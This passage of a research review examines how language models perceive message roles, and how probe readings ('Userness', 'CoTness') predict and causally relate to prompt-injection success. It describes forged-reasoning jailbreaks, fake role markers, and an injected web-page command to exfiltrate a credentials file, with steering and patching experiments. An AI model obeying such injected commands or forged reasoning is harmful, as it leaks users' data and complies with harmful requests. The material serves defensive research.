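These differences may exist because developers have trained newer models against injections that rely on content. Edelman and colleagues studied the effect of such training in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Its conversations consist of random tokens, with different token frequencies in user messages and tool messages. The frequencies in the assistant's reply depend on whether it follows a user message or a tool message, so the model must identify who spoke last to predict the reply.

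Training had three stages. In pretraining, 90% of the documents had no markers between messages, and the rest used markers made of ordinary tokens. Instruction tuning added special tokens around every message. In adversarial training, half of the documents included messages with the other speaker's token frequencies, but the correct reply still depended on the true role.

After instruction tuning, the model was almost perfect on normal conversations and resisted fake markers, but misleading content caused errors. It attended mostly to nearby content tokens. Adversarial training fixed that weakness, but the model then attended to the role name after the latest marker and did not distinguish real markers from fake ones. An injection that combined fake markers with matching content worked both before and after adversarial training. The researchers trained 64 copies from different random starting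 points, and a three-layer version gave similar results.

They also constructed a two-layer transformer by hand to show how one small network can follow any of three rules. For each ordinary token x, the network holds a content score

ℓ(x) = log [D_user(x) / D_tool(x)]

where D_user(x) and D_tool(x) are the token's frequencies in user and tool messages. A token three times as common in user messages scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The first layer averages these scores over neighbouring tokens to give a content summary C_j at each position j. It also records whether a real or a fake start marker comes just before each token, as s_j^real and s_j^fake. The second layer decides how much attention to pay to each position using

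S_j = κj + γ·start_j + β(n_j + s_j^real + η·s_j^fake)

Here start_j is 1 at a real start marker and n_j is 1 at the word "user" or "tool". The term κj favours recent positions, γ favours real markers, where the content summaries are stored, and β favours role words that follow a marker. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fake marker counts. The output is

z = Σ_j α_j [(1 − w)C_j + w·r_j]

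where α_j is the attention on position j, and r_j is +1 at the word "user", −1 at "tool" and 0 elsewhere. A positive z means user. With w = 0 the network goes by content, and with w = 1 it goes by role words, provided that the attention settings match.

| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
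| Read the role after any marker (η = 1) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role after a real marker (η = 0) | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for content hold with high probability when the messages meet certain conditions on length and distinctiveness. The entries for the two marker rules always hold for conversations up to a maximum length.

In a conversation without fake markers, s_j^fake is zero everywhere, so changing η does not affect the network's hidden states or output. Neither instruction tuning nor adversarial training included fake markers, so neither stage pushed this network toward the secure rule, whereas in pretraining imitation markers had correctly labeled the speaker. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training would find these particular weights, but the trained models behaved as the construction suggests.

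Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, showed a similar pattern. It identified every speaker correctly in normal conversations and none in conversations with misleading content or fake markers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers, then tested both on injections left out of training. The copy trained on misleading content scored 100% on new injections of that kind, 36% on most fake markers, and 0% on markers imitating Qwen's own format. The copy trained on fake markers scored 100% on all new markers, including those imitating Qwen's format, but still scored 0% on misleading content.

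Each copy handled unseen examples of one kind of cue, so it learned something general about that kind, but it learned almost nothing about the other. The training and the test both used questions about authorship, so the scores do not show whether either copy would act more safely as an agent. However, they imply that a model's resistance to user-like text in tool output is weak evidence that it reads the true tags.

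### One feature or several?

The results on position and plain-text labels give some support to Ye and colleagues' view that a tag and the matching style activate a single internal feature, because so many different cues are unlikely to move the same probe readings by coincidence. But separate features would produce the same readings even if they overlapped only in the directions the probe reads.

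The output of a probe for five roles depends on four differences between scores, so in a space of 3,000 dimensions, changes along at least 2,996 independent directions don't affect it. Most of the change that Mogford measured when he compared styles of fake reasoning lay along these directions.

Probes trained to predict the same outcome can also find different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three linear probes that predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will follow the system or the user when their instructions conflict. The first used the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, **μ**₊ − **μ**₋. The second multiplied that difference by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance within each class, which reduces the weight of noisy entries. The third was a logistic regression. Their best balanced accuracies were 81%, 97% and 92%, at different layers,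 and the three directions were geometrically distinct.

For example, if the class averages differ by (1, 1) and the two entries are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4, the simple difference points along (1, 1) and the direction adjusted for variance points along (1, 0.25). These directions are about 31 degrees apart, yet both separate the classes. A probe that finds a direction for "user" therefore hasn't necessarily found the one the model uses.

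Edelman and colleagues' hand-built network shows how a model could appear to have one feature or several, depending on the layer examined. After the first layer, the content summary and the role words occupy separate entries of the hidden state. The second layer adds them into the single number z. A researcher would therefore find two features in the earlier layer but only one in z, which responds to both content and structure. Real models may combine their cues in a similar way, though nobody has traced such a circuit in gpt-oss-20b.

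The fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-27B are also evidence that a tag and the matching style do not leave exactly the same trace at every layer. After training against misleading content, the model ignored style but still read the real tags in normal conversations with 100% accuracy. It could not have done this if the traces were identical, because no later step could have told them apart. However, fine-tuning may have changed how the cues enter the hidden states, so this result does not show how the original model combined them.

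## Does the probe reading predict whether an attack succeeds?

A role probe can be useful even if nobody knows exactly which internal feature it reads, as long as its readings predict what the model will do. Ye and colleagues tested this on two attacks, one that imitates the model's own reasoning and one that imitates the user. They varied each attack's style or surroundings, which changed its CoTness or Userness, but kept the request the same.

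### Forged reasoning

The attack on reasoning, called CoT Forgery, puts a harmful request and a passage of fake reasoning in the same user message. Another language model writes the passage in the style of the target model's reasoning, arguing that the request is allowed. The target model should weigh this argument and reject it if it treats the passage as the user's text. But if it mistakes the passage for its own reasoning, it may act on the conclusion, because reasoning models normally build on their earlier reasoning without rechecking it.

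The researchers tried the attack on six OpenAI models from 2025, using StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when they were sent unaltered or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the attack success rate exceeded 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on three GPT-5 models. In their companion essay, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack.

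The attack's success depended much more on the style of the forged passage than on the quality of its argument. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with irrelevant justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and 63% of the time with plausible ones. When the auxiliary model reworded each forged passage in ordinary language but kept its argument, the average ASR fell from 61% to 10%.

The edits described earlier, which lowered CoTness in gpt-oss-20b, also lowered the ASR:

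| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn fragments into normal sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Reword completely | 20% | 10% |

In a straight-line fit to the six rows, ASR drops by about 8.6 points for every 10-point drop in CoTness, and the correlation is 0.99. Correlations between averages are usually much higher than correlations between individual cases, so the 0.99 overstates how well CoTness would predict whether a single attempt succeeds.

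The exact levels are also uncertain. The ASR in the top row is 61%, but gpt-oss-20b's ASR in the main test was more than 80%. Completely reworded passages have a CoTness of 20% in this table but averaged 29% in the larger analysis of all 313 requests. The table is better evidence for the order of the changes than for the size of each effect.

The larger analysis covered 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, with a styled and a reworded forgery for each request. The styled forgeries averaged 79% CoTness and 3% Userness. Their CoTness exceeded the 68% average for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because the forgeries exaggerate the typical features of that reasoning. The reworded forgeries averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the probe mostly classified them correctly as user text.

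Ye and colleagues grouped the attempts by the forged text's CoTness, the probe's measure of how strongly the model perceives text as its own reasoning. The attack success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. These readings were available at prefill, before the model generated any text.

In a styled forgery, CoTness started low and rose as the model read further, so a monitor that read only the first few tokens would underestimate the final CoTness. CoTness never reached the level of real reasoning in a reworded forgery.

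The design limits what the rise from 9% to 90% can show, because half of the attempts were styled, half were reworded, and the two halves differed greatly in both CoTness and success. The lowest groups must therefore be mostly reworded passages and the highest mostly styled ones. A classifier that only distinguished reworded passages from styled ones would produce much of the same pattern. In his small replication, Mogford found that the probe's predictive power collapsed once he held style fixed.

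### One command in 212 wrappers

To test ordinary agent injections, the researchers needed to vary Userness instead of CoTness. They could not do this by removing a style, because users do not share one. If they had rewritten the command, a change in success might have meant only that the model recognised some wordings as attacks. They therefore used the 212 wrappers described earlier, which leave the command unchanged.

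The wrappers were 73 plain statements of who was speaking, 42 sets of message markers copied from 14 other models, 67 variations on such markers, and 30 controls that named no role. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b and had a command line and a workspace containing a file of simulated credentials. Its task was to summarise a web page. The hidden command was to find the file and send it to an outside server, and an attack succeeded if the agent did so.

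In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers drew a wrapper and one of ten Wikipedia pages at random. The attack success rate rose almost steadily with the command's Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

Labels that named the user could have made the attack more effective for some reason unrelated to Userness. The researchers found, however, that success also rose with Userness among the wrappers that named the user. They then fitted a logistic regression to all the trials:

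ln[p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·D_user − 0.64·D_tool

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and U is the command's Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. D_user is 1 if the wrapper attributes the command to the user, D_tool is 1 if it attributes the command to tool output, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are 0 in the baseline category, where the wrapper attributes the command to the assistant.

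For a baseline wrapper with a Userness of 0.2, the right-hand side is −2.16 + 1.20 = −0.96. Applying the sigmoid function gives σ(−0.96), or about 28%. With a Userness of 0.8, the right-hand side is −2.16 + 4.81 = 2.65, and the probability is about 93%. The same calculation gives these values for the other categories:

| Role named by the wrapper | Userness 0.2 | Userness 0.5 | Userness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
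| Tool | 17% | 55% | 88% |
| Assistant | 28% | 70% | 93% |
| User | 47% | 84% | 97% |

The coefficient on Userness is 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30 and a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 8.6. An increase of 0.1 in Userness therefore multiplies the odds that an attack succeeds by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.4. The association is clear, but its strength is not precisely known.

At a given level of Userness, the label still helps predict whether an attack succeeds. The odds of success for a wrapper that names the user are about 2.3 times those for one that names the assistant, and the odds for a wrapper that names a tool are about half those for the assistant. The evidence for these two differences is weaker than for Userness, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.043. Either the label affects the outcome in ways that Userness does not capture, or the probe measures the perceived speaker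 imperfectly and the label makes up for some of the error.

The equation fits less well at the extremes. The lowest success rate it can predict is about 6%, for a tool label and a Userness of zero, but only 2% of attacks in the lowest group succeeded. In the highest group, 70% succeeded. The equation predicts that rate at a Userness of about 0.36 for wrappers that name the user and 0.50 for the baseline, so few trials can have had a Userness near 0.8, and the 93% figure is probably an extrapolation.

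The 1,000 trials also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would. There are only 2,120 possible pairs of a wrapper and a page, and 1,000 random draws would include about 800 different pairs. Each wrapper appears in fewer than five trials on average. The regression's standard errors account for similarities between trials that share a wrapper, but not for how the result might change with a different command, because every trial used the same one.

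Many models refuse that command no matter who gives it. For a harmless request, such as adding an event to a calendar, an attack's success might depend less on Userness. For a more alarming request, the model might refuse even when Userness is near 1. The slope and intercept could both change, so a threshold chosen on these trials might be badly wrong for another command.

The choice of model matters too. In an earlier test with 100 web pages, plain injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. When injections almost never succeed, there is little variation for a probe to predict. But gpt-oss-20b also separates the roles unusually well, so the method may look better on it than it would on other models. Edelman and colleagues, who trained similar probes on two other models, called the original design "an inconsistent interpretability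 tool".

### Conflicts between system and user

If role probes measure something general about authority, they should also help predict which instruction a model follows when nobody is attacking it. Ye and colleagues tested this with 160 prompts in which a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction. The prompts came from Geng, Li and colleagues, who had found that six leading models struggled to rank instructions consistently, even in simple conflicts over formatting.

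The researchers recorded hidden states from gpt-oss-20b before it replied. They used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.74. Predicting from the number of tokens gave 0.59, predicting from the average size of the activations gave 0.60, and training on shuffled labels gave 0.52.

The comparison with token count matters because Systemness falls with distance from the start of the input. A longer system prompt could therefore lower Systemness and change the model's behaviour even if the two were otherwise unrelated, but length alone was a much weaker predictor. With 160 prompts, the estimate is still rough. If each side won half the conflicts, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.82.

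*How Language Models Choose Sides*, an August 2026 study by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and others, examined the same kind of conflict on a much larger scale. It used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose, and ordinary code checked which one the reply followed. The researchers combined each pair with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of phrasing, and swapped which instruction came from the system. Including the control conditions, they tested each of eight models on 114,800 prompts.

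All the models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict. When they did, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers put both instructions in a single user message. Moving one of them to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

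The three Llama-3.1-8B probes compared earlier were trained to predict the outcomes of these conflicts from the hidden state at the last input token, using equal numbers of conflicts won by each side. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 97%. Shuffling the labels reduced this to about 50%.

Much of that accuracy is possible without hidden states. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, so a classifier given only the conflict, how each side phrased its instruction, and which side had which instruction was right 80% of the time. The hidden states therefore added 17 points. For Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes reached 95% and 93%, against 75% and 77% for the simpler classifier. However, only the Llama peak is a prediction from the input alone, because the Qwen peak came from the last generated token and the gpt-oss peak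 from the first.

The probes also transferred poorly. In Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 50% and 56%, close to chance. Even on the category they were trained on, they averaged only 68% and 65%. The high overall scores may depend partly on differences between categories, although the single-category probes also had fewer training examples. Probes trained at the end of the system message and tested at other positions did no better than chance.

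The 97% figure is not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.74, because the measures, test sets and training all differ. A probe trained on outcomes can use anything that helps predict the winner, including how easy each format is for the model. A role probe is trained only on tags, and Ye and colleagues needed outcome labels just to turn two of its readings into a prediction. Edelman and colleagues take the Llama and Qwen results as evidence that models linearly encode beliefs about where instructions come from. The results are consistent with that, but they directly show only that the model's choice is readable.

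The Llama experiments also tested whether changing the hidden state could change which instruction the model followed. During generation, the researchers added a fixed vector to the hidden states at layer 12, a method called steering. They used four of the conflicts and excluded incoherent replies from the score. Without steering, 13.2% of the replies followed the system. Adding the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised this to 53.0%, although the rate hardly changed in two of the eight arrangements.

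The direction that separated the outcomes best at that layer raised system compliance only to 15.6%, and it also caused refusals and repetition. A direction that predicts the outcome very well can therefore be almost useless for controlling it. Steering can also produce replies that fit neither outcome. In an example from Zeng's earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt required French and the user demanded English. After steering, the model wrote in English that it could respond only in French.

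### From group averages to a single input

A monitor has to judge one input at a time, and Userness could be only a moderate predictor of whether an individual attack succeeds, even though the success rate rose from 2% to 70% in the agent trials. As a hypothetical example, suppose the trials formed ten equal groups whose success rates rose in even steps from 2% to 70%, and that Userness gave no further information within a group. The AUROC would then be about 0.77. Thirty percent of the attacks in the highest group would fail, and many successful attacks would lie in the middle groups.

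A success rate of 70% can arise in two ways. In one, the agent always obeys 70 of 100 inputs and always ignores the other 30, so a better probe could in principle tell the two groups apart. In the other, the agent has a 70% chance of obeying each input every time it runs. No reading taken before generation could then predict the result of a particular run, because the result depends on which tokens the model samples.

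Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of the outcome is already settled when an agent reads an injection. They replayed AgentDojo episodes up to that moment and let the agent continue several times from exactly the same state. If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from state s, and ȳ is the overall rate of obedience, the settled share is

V = Var[p(s)] / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

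The numerator is the variance between states, and the denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. For example, suppose two states are equally common, and the agent obeys 90% of the time from one and 10% from the other. The overall rate is 0.5, the variance between states is 0.16, and the total variance is 0.25, so V is 0.64. The remaining 36% of the variance arises after the agent has read the injection. A probe reading taken at that moment is the same for every run from a given state, so it can't explain any of that 36%.

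With reasoning turned off, V was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B, so the model's response was mostly settled as soon as it had read the injection. With reasoning turned on, V fell to 0.62, and to 0.35 in the travel environment. When Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning short and let the model continue from there, they found that the decision formed gradually during reasoning.

The share also varied between models. It was only 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.53 for a small Nemotron model, even with reasoning turned off. gpt-oss-20b was not among the models tested, but it reasons before it acts, so sampling probably accounts for some of the failures in the highest Userness group, though how many is unknown.

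Chance also affects the labels used to judge a probe. Two runs of a reasoning agent from the same state had the same outcome in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. If an attack has a 70% chance of success but fails in the one recorded run, a probe that gave it a high score will appear wrong. Testing each input several times and comparing the probe's score with the success rate would be fairer.

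Jia and colleagues trained linear probes and simple word-frequency classifiers to predict, when the agent read the injection, whether it would obey. On user tasks left out of training, they reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, which left considerable room for improvement because the highest possible values were between 0.83 and 0.99. These probes learned from outcomes and did not measure roles, so the result does not set a limit for Userness. But it shows that chance is only part of the difficulty, and that predicting obedience on an unfamiliar task is hard even for a probe trained to do it.

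Evidence that role readings predict attack success in newer models is limited. Gupta and Tembey adapted a role probe to two models from 2026 and found that it separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it separated failed ones. However, they measured Systemness, not Userness. The link between role readings and success may also weaken as models change. According to Ye and colleagues, the newer closed models seem to resist forged reasoning because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't match their own style, not because they perceive roles correctly. In such a model, a forgery might have high CoTness and still fail.

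## Does the perceived speaker cause the model to obey?

High Userness correlated with obedience in the wrapper trials, and high CoTness correlated with successful forgeries. The model may obey because it perceives the command as the user's. Alternatively, the attacker's framing may change something else that makes the model obey, while the perceived speaker also shifts without causing the obedience. Mogford compares the probe in this second account to a thermometer, which can identify sick people even though cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure them.

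If userness only correlates with obedience, a monitor can still use it, but a new kind of attack could break the correlation. Suppose models obey whatever looks like the newest request in the conversation, and the wrappers that made commands look new also happened to name the user. An attacker could then look for a wrapper that makes a command look new while still resembling tool output. The agent would obey, but userness would stay low and the monitor would miss the attack. If obedience instead depends on perceiving a user, an attack that avoids that perception should fail.

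A defence that edits hidden states depends more directly on the answer, because lowering the Userness of a command in a web page protects an agent only if the edit changes something the model acts on.

### Framing as an instrument

Charles Ye (username charlescye), the role confusion study's first author, explained its causal argument in a reply to Mogford. He claims that role confusion, which the probe measures from the outside, causes injections to succeed. He does not claim that moving a hidden state along the probe's direction would change behaviour. Researchers cannot set the perceived role directly, so he uses instrumental variables, a method from economics.

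For example, researchers may want to know whether exercise lowers blood pressure. They can't force anyone to exercise, and people who choose to exercise differ from those who don't, so they send gym vouchers to a random half of the participants. The voucher is the instrument. The key assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that a voucher can affect blood pressure only by getting people to exercise. If that assumption holds and the voucher group ends up with lower blood pressure, then exercise must have lowered it.

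In the wrapper experiment, the wrapper corresponds to the voucher. The researchers chose it at random and kept the command the same. Ye then considers three possible explanations for the link between Userness and success: role confusion causes success, success causes role confusion, or a third factor causes both. He rejects the second because Userness is measured before the model generates its response. A third factor, he argues, would have to vary with real role tags when the text stays the same, respond to fake role labels, and influence compliance. Anything that did all three would be role identity or a component of it.

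A simple model shows how much depends on the exclusion restriction. Let Z be 1 for a user label and 0 for a tool label, X the perceived role, and Y the chance of success. Leaving out random variation,

X = πZ and Y = βX + γZ

where π is the label's effect on perceived role, β is the effect of perceived role on success, and γ is any effect of the label by another route. Changing the label raises X by π and Y by βπ + γ, so the ratio of the two changes is β + γ/π. This equals β only if γ is zero. Suppose a user label raises perceived role by 0.3 and success by 30 percentage points. The ratio is 1.0, and without another route β is 1.0 as well. If 15 of the 30 points came by another route, β would be 0.5, and if all 30 did, it would be zero. The observed changes are identical in all three cases.

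In the elimination argument, Ye looks for one factor that explains all of the results, but a wrapper could both raise Userness and, independently, make the command look like the start of a new message. The second effect could make the model obey even if it did not vary with role tags.

Message boundaries affect which instruction a model follows. When Laddha and colleagues moved two conflicting lines from one message into separate ones, the first line lost much of its advantage, even though both lines kept the user role. They did not measure perceived role, so the boundary might have changed that too. Still, 109 of the 212 wrappers copied or varied the message markers of chat templates, so an apparent boundary may account for some of the wrappers' success.

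In the regression that Ye and colleagues fitted to the wrapper trials, the label still predicted success at a given Userness. This also suggests a problem, because two wrappers with the same Userness should succeed equally often, whatever their wording, if perceived role is the only route to success and the probe measures it well.

Other evidence supports Ye. Many of the wrappers that named the user differed only in details such as capital letters and spacing, yet success still rose with Userness. Any rival cause would have to vary with Userness across those small changes. That cause could be part of what a user role means. A real user tag implies that the text comes from a person and that it needs a response, and the second implication alone might produce obedience. Under Ye's argument, this is role confusion. The difference would matter little to a monitor, but the model would then be responding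 more to a request for action than to a belief about who is speaking.

The argument is weaker for forged reasoning, where the instrument is writing style. The rewording prompt told the auxiliary model to keep the content but avoid unusual syntax, repetition and terminology, and to stay within one paragraph. Any of these changes could make the forged reasoning less persuasive without changing who seems to have written it. Ye concedes that confounding is harder to rule out here.

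### Steering and patching

Researchers can test the two accounts more directly by changing a hidden state while the text stays the same. Activation steering adds a vector **v** to the hidden state:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

where α sets the strength. Activation patching replaces the hidden state, or part of it, with one recorded while the model processed a different input, called the donor. In both cases the model then continues its computation as usual, and the researchers see whether its behaviour changes.

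Almost any behaviour breaks down if the change is large enough, so both methods need controls. In *Who is In Charge?*, for example, a steering vector meant to strengthen the system message shortened replies whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. In one of the two arrangements, a random vector shortened them too. The protocol in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares each candidate direction with 100 random directions of the same length and 10 directions based on irrelevant pairs of words. A candidate counts as causal only if its effect clearly exceeds those of both groups.

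Patching can fail in the same way. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, took runs in which a model complied with an attack and replaced the hidden state at the last input token with the average from runs that resisted. Patching layer 24 of 36 made Qwen3-4B resist in about 90% of cases when the attack was in the user's message, far more than random vectors of equal length did. For attacks in retrieved content, the patch worked at best 43.3% of the time, no better than a random vector. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of retrieved topics, which they say blurred the average.

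Before concluding that a direction has no effect, researchers need a positive control, which is a test showing that their setup can change the behaviour at all.

### Mogford's replication

Mogford used both methods on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions, each accompanied by a styled or a reworded forgery. He first steered along the probe's reasoning direction. When steering brought CoTness to about 0.93, the styled forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%. Because success differed so much at the same CoTness, CoTness seemed to be only an indicator of obedience, not a cause.

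As a positive control, Mogford then built a direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused. Steering the reworded forgeries towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the styled ones towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, these are changes of only one and two answers. Since even a direction built to change the outcome had little effect, the failure of the CoTness direction means little, and Mogford withdrew his conclusion.

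Patching had a stronger effect. Mogford took the hidden states of the whole forged passage at layers 8, 12 and 16 from the reworded run and put them into the styled run, which lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%. The part of this change along the role probe's directions was too small to test alone, so he enlarged it and compared it with an equally enlarged change in four random dimensions. The two had similar effects (p = 0.6), and a random disturbance as large as the full transplant suppressed the attack as much as the transplant did (p = 1.0). With only 16 questions, these tests could easily have missed a real difference, so it remains unclear whether the role component has a specific effect.

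Mogford also gives two reasons, neither of which requires an intervention, to suspect that CoTness accompanies obedience without causing it. One is that 95% of the difference between styled and reworded forgeries lies outside the probe's role directions. But four random dimensions out of 3,000 would hold only about 0.13% of a vector's squared length on average. If the role directions hold 5% of it, that is nearly 40 times the share expected by chance, so the rewording affects perceived role far more than a random change would.

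The other is that CoTness stopped predicting success once he held style fixed. Ye replied that the method needs large differences in CoTness, which a single style doesn't provide. A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. If the correlation over the full range is r, and the spread of CoTness shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

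With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, r′ is about 0.22, which would probably go undetected in a small sample even if CoTness were the true cause. The collapse is therefore compatible with both accounts.

Ye added that his team's early steering results had looked good but turned out not to be robust, and that the team had not tested much further.

### A direction from tool to user

In July 2026, a follow-up experiment succeeded in steering Userness in the same model. The researchers prepared two versions of a web page containing the credential-stealing command from the wrapper trials. Message markers borrowed from another model's template attributed the command to the user in one version and to a tool in the other. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11 in each version, then subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a direction from tool to user.

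They added this direction to the command labelled as tool text and let the agent run. As the strength increased, the attack success rate rose steadily from nearly zero to nearly 80%, well above the rate with a random vector. When the command was labelled as user text, subtracting the direction lowered the success rate to nearly zero. They confirmed with a role probe at layer 14 that the edits changed the perceived role. Userness or Toolness approached 1 with edits less than half as long as a typical hidden state.

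There were 50 runs at each strength and 20 for each random control. Forty successes in 50 runs would give a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, so chance cannot explain the rise. General damage to the model cannot explain it either, because the agent has to find a file and send it out in several steps, which a random disturbance is unlikely to cause. The fall to near zero is weaker evidence, since many kinds of disturbance could stop an attack.

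The experiment improves on the wrapper trials because the text, including the tool label, stays the same. It shows that changing the hidden states of the command is enough to produce obedience. But the steering vector contains everything that the two labels did to those states, so if the user label also made the command look like a new message, the vector carries that effect too. The probe confirms that Userness rose, but not that the rise caused the obedience. Steering with the part of the vector that the probe reads, and separately with the remainder, would help to show whether it did.

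The researchers suggest that Mogford's steering failed because probe directions are fitted to predict roles, not to change behaviour, and because a single direction may not capture writing style. They did not try to steer CoTness, so their result does not answer his question about forged reasoning.

### Exchanging only the role component

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separated the two parts of a hidden state in this way, but for a different kind of role. Its "source role" is whether the model should carry out a piece of text or treat it as data. For example, the user is the speaker in both "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76", but the model should carry out the calculation only in the first. The study therefore concerns the authority a command has within a task, which often depends on who the speaker is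 but is distinct from the speaker's identity.

The researchers first checked that a linear probe could read this role without relying on format. They combined 60 commands, six families of phrasing, two roles and two formats, plain and quoted, to make 1,440 prompts. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between role and format after training, so that a probe that had learned to detect quotation marks would fail. For instance, if instructions tended to be plain and data quoted during training, instructions tended to be quoted and data plain in the test.

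The probe had an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including length, position, punctuation and format, had an AUROC of 0.508. These features do not include the words, which also differ between the roles. When the researchers left out a whole family of phrasing, the probe still reached 0.951 and 0.943, so it had not simply memorised the words of one template. The probe may still be detecting which task the user requested, since executing and summarising are different tasks.

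For the causal test, they used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name a tool, either a weather service or a calculator. If **h** is the original hidden state, **h**ᴰ the donor's, and **d** a direction of length 1 pointing from data to instruction, the two patches are

**h**∥ = **h** + [**d** · (**h**ᴰ − **h**)]**d**

**h**⊥ = **h**ᴰ − [**d** · (**h**ᴰ − **h**)]**d**

The first patch copies only the donor's position along the role direction, and the second copies everything else. For example, if **d** = (1, 0), **h** = (1, 4) and **h**ᴰ = (5, 2), the patches produce (5, 4) and (1, 2). The researchers estimated **d** from separate prompts and applied the patches at the last input token of Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the share of tool choices that each patch changed.

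| Layer | Whole state | Role component only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues call this a gap between readability and actionability, because a probe could read the role at layers where changing it had almost no effect. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap for attacks in user messages. Probes could detect an attack from the first layer, but patching had little effect until late in the network.

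The large effect of the role component is surprising, because both prompts in a pair are instructions. They differ in the tool they require, so a direction that represented only source role should carry little of that difference. Yet at layer 18 the role component accounted for most of the change in the model's preference between the tools. The direction may have picked up something about upcoming actions, since in the training prompts an instruction calls for an action and data calls for a summary. Yu and colleagues say the test shows sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate role. It therefore does not show that a change in the perceived speaker caused the model to change tools.

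### Edits during attacks

Yu and colleagues also edited hidden states during attacks, without using a donor. Their edit reduces a state's position along a direction whenever it exceeds the average for harmless prompts:

**h** ← **h** − λ · max(0, **h** · **d** − μ) · **d**

where μ is that average and λ is the strength. They mostly used λ = 32, which goes far beyond restoring a normal value. A state 0.5 above the average ends up 15.5 below it. The size of the push also depends on the excess, so a random direction may receive a gentler edit than the one under test.

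Editing along the role direction made synthetic attacks less successful. At layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the edit lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26% without affecting accuracy on harmless tasks. In another test, injected text tried to insert a malicious value, such as the attacker's email address, into a tool call. The edit lowered the success rate of this attack from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 1.3 points.

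On AgentDojo, the same direction did almost nothing. The researchers compared it with directions they had computed from earlier AgentDojo runs by subtracting the average state of runs that resisted from that of runs in which the attack had succeeded. These are the results for 240 attacks in the Slack environment:

| Direction of the edit | ASR, Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% | 32.5% |
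| Source role | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Success minus resistance, from Slack | 21.2% | 19.5% |

At the layer the researchers edited in Qwen, the role direction separated successful attacks from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.727 on another set of AgentDojo runs, yet editing it did not change the outcome. Mogford's thermometer account would explain both results. However, this evidence covers only one direction at one layer, and the model might represent source role differently in long agent runs than in short synthetic prompts.

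The directions that worked came from attack outcomes, so they may include anything that distinguishes a successful attack from a failed one. Their effects still depended on which tokens were edited. In a separate set of 96 Qwen runs with a baseline attack success rate of 84.4%, editing the last input token before the agent's next action lowered the rate to 31.3%, and editing the injected text lowered it to 28.1%. Editing a random token left it at 83.3%. The pattern was similar in Llama.

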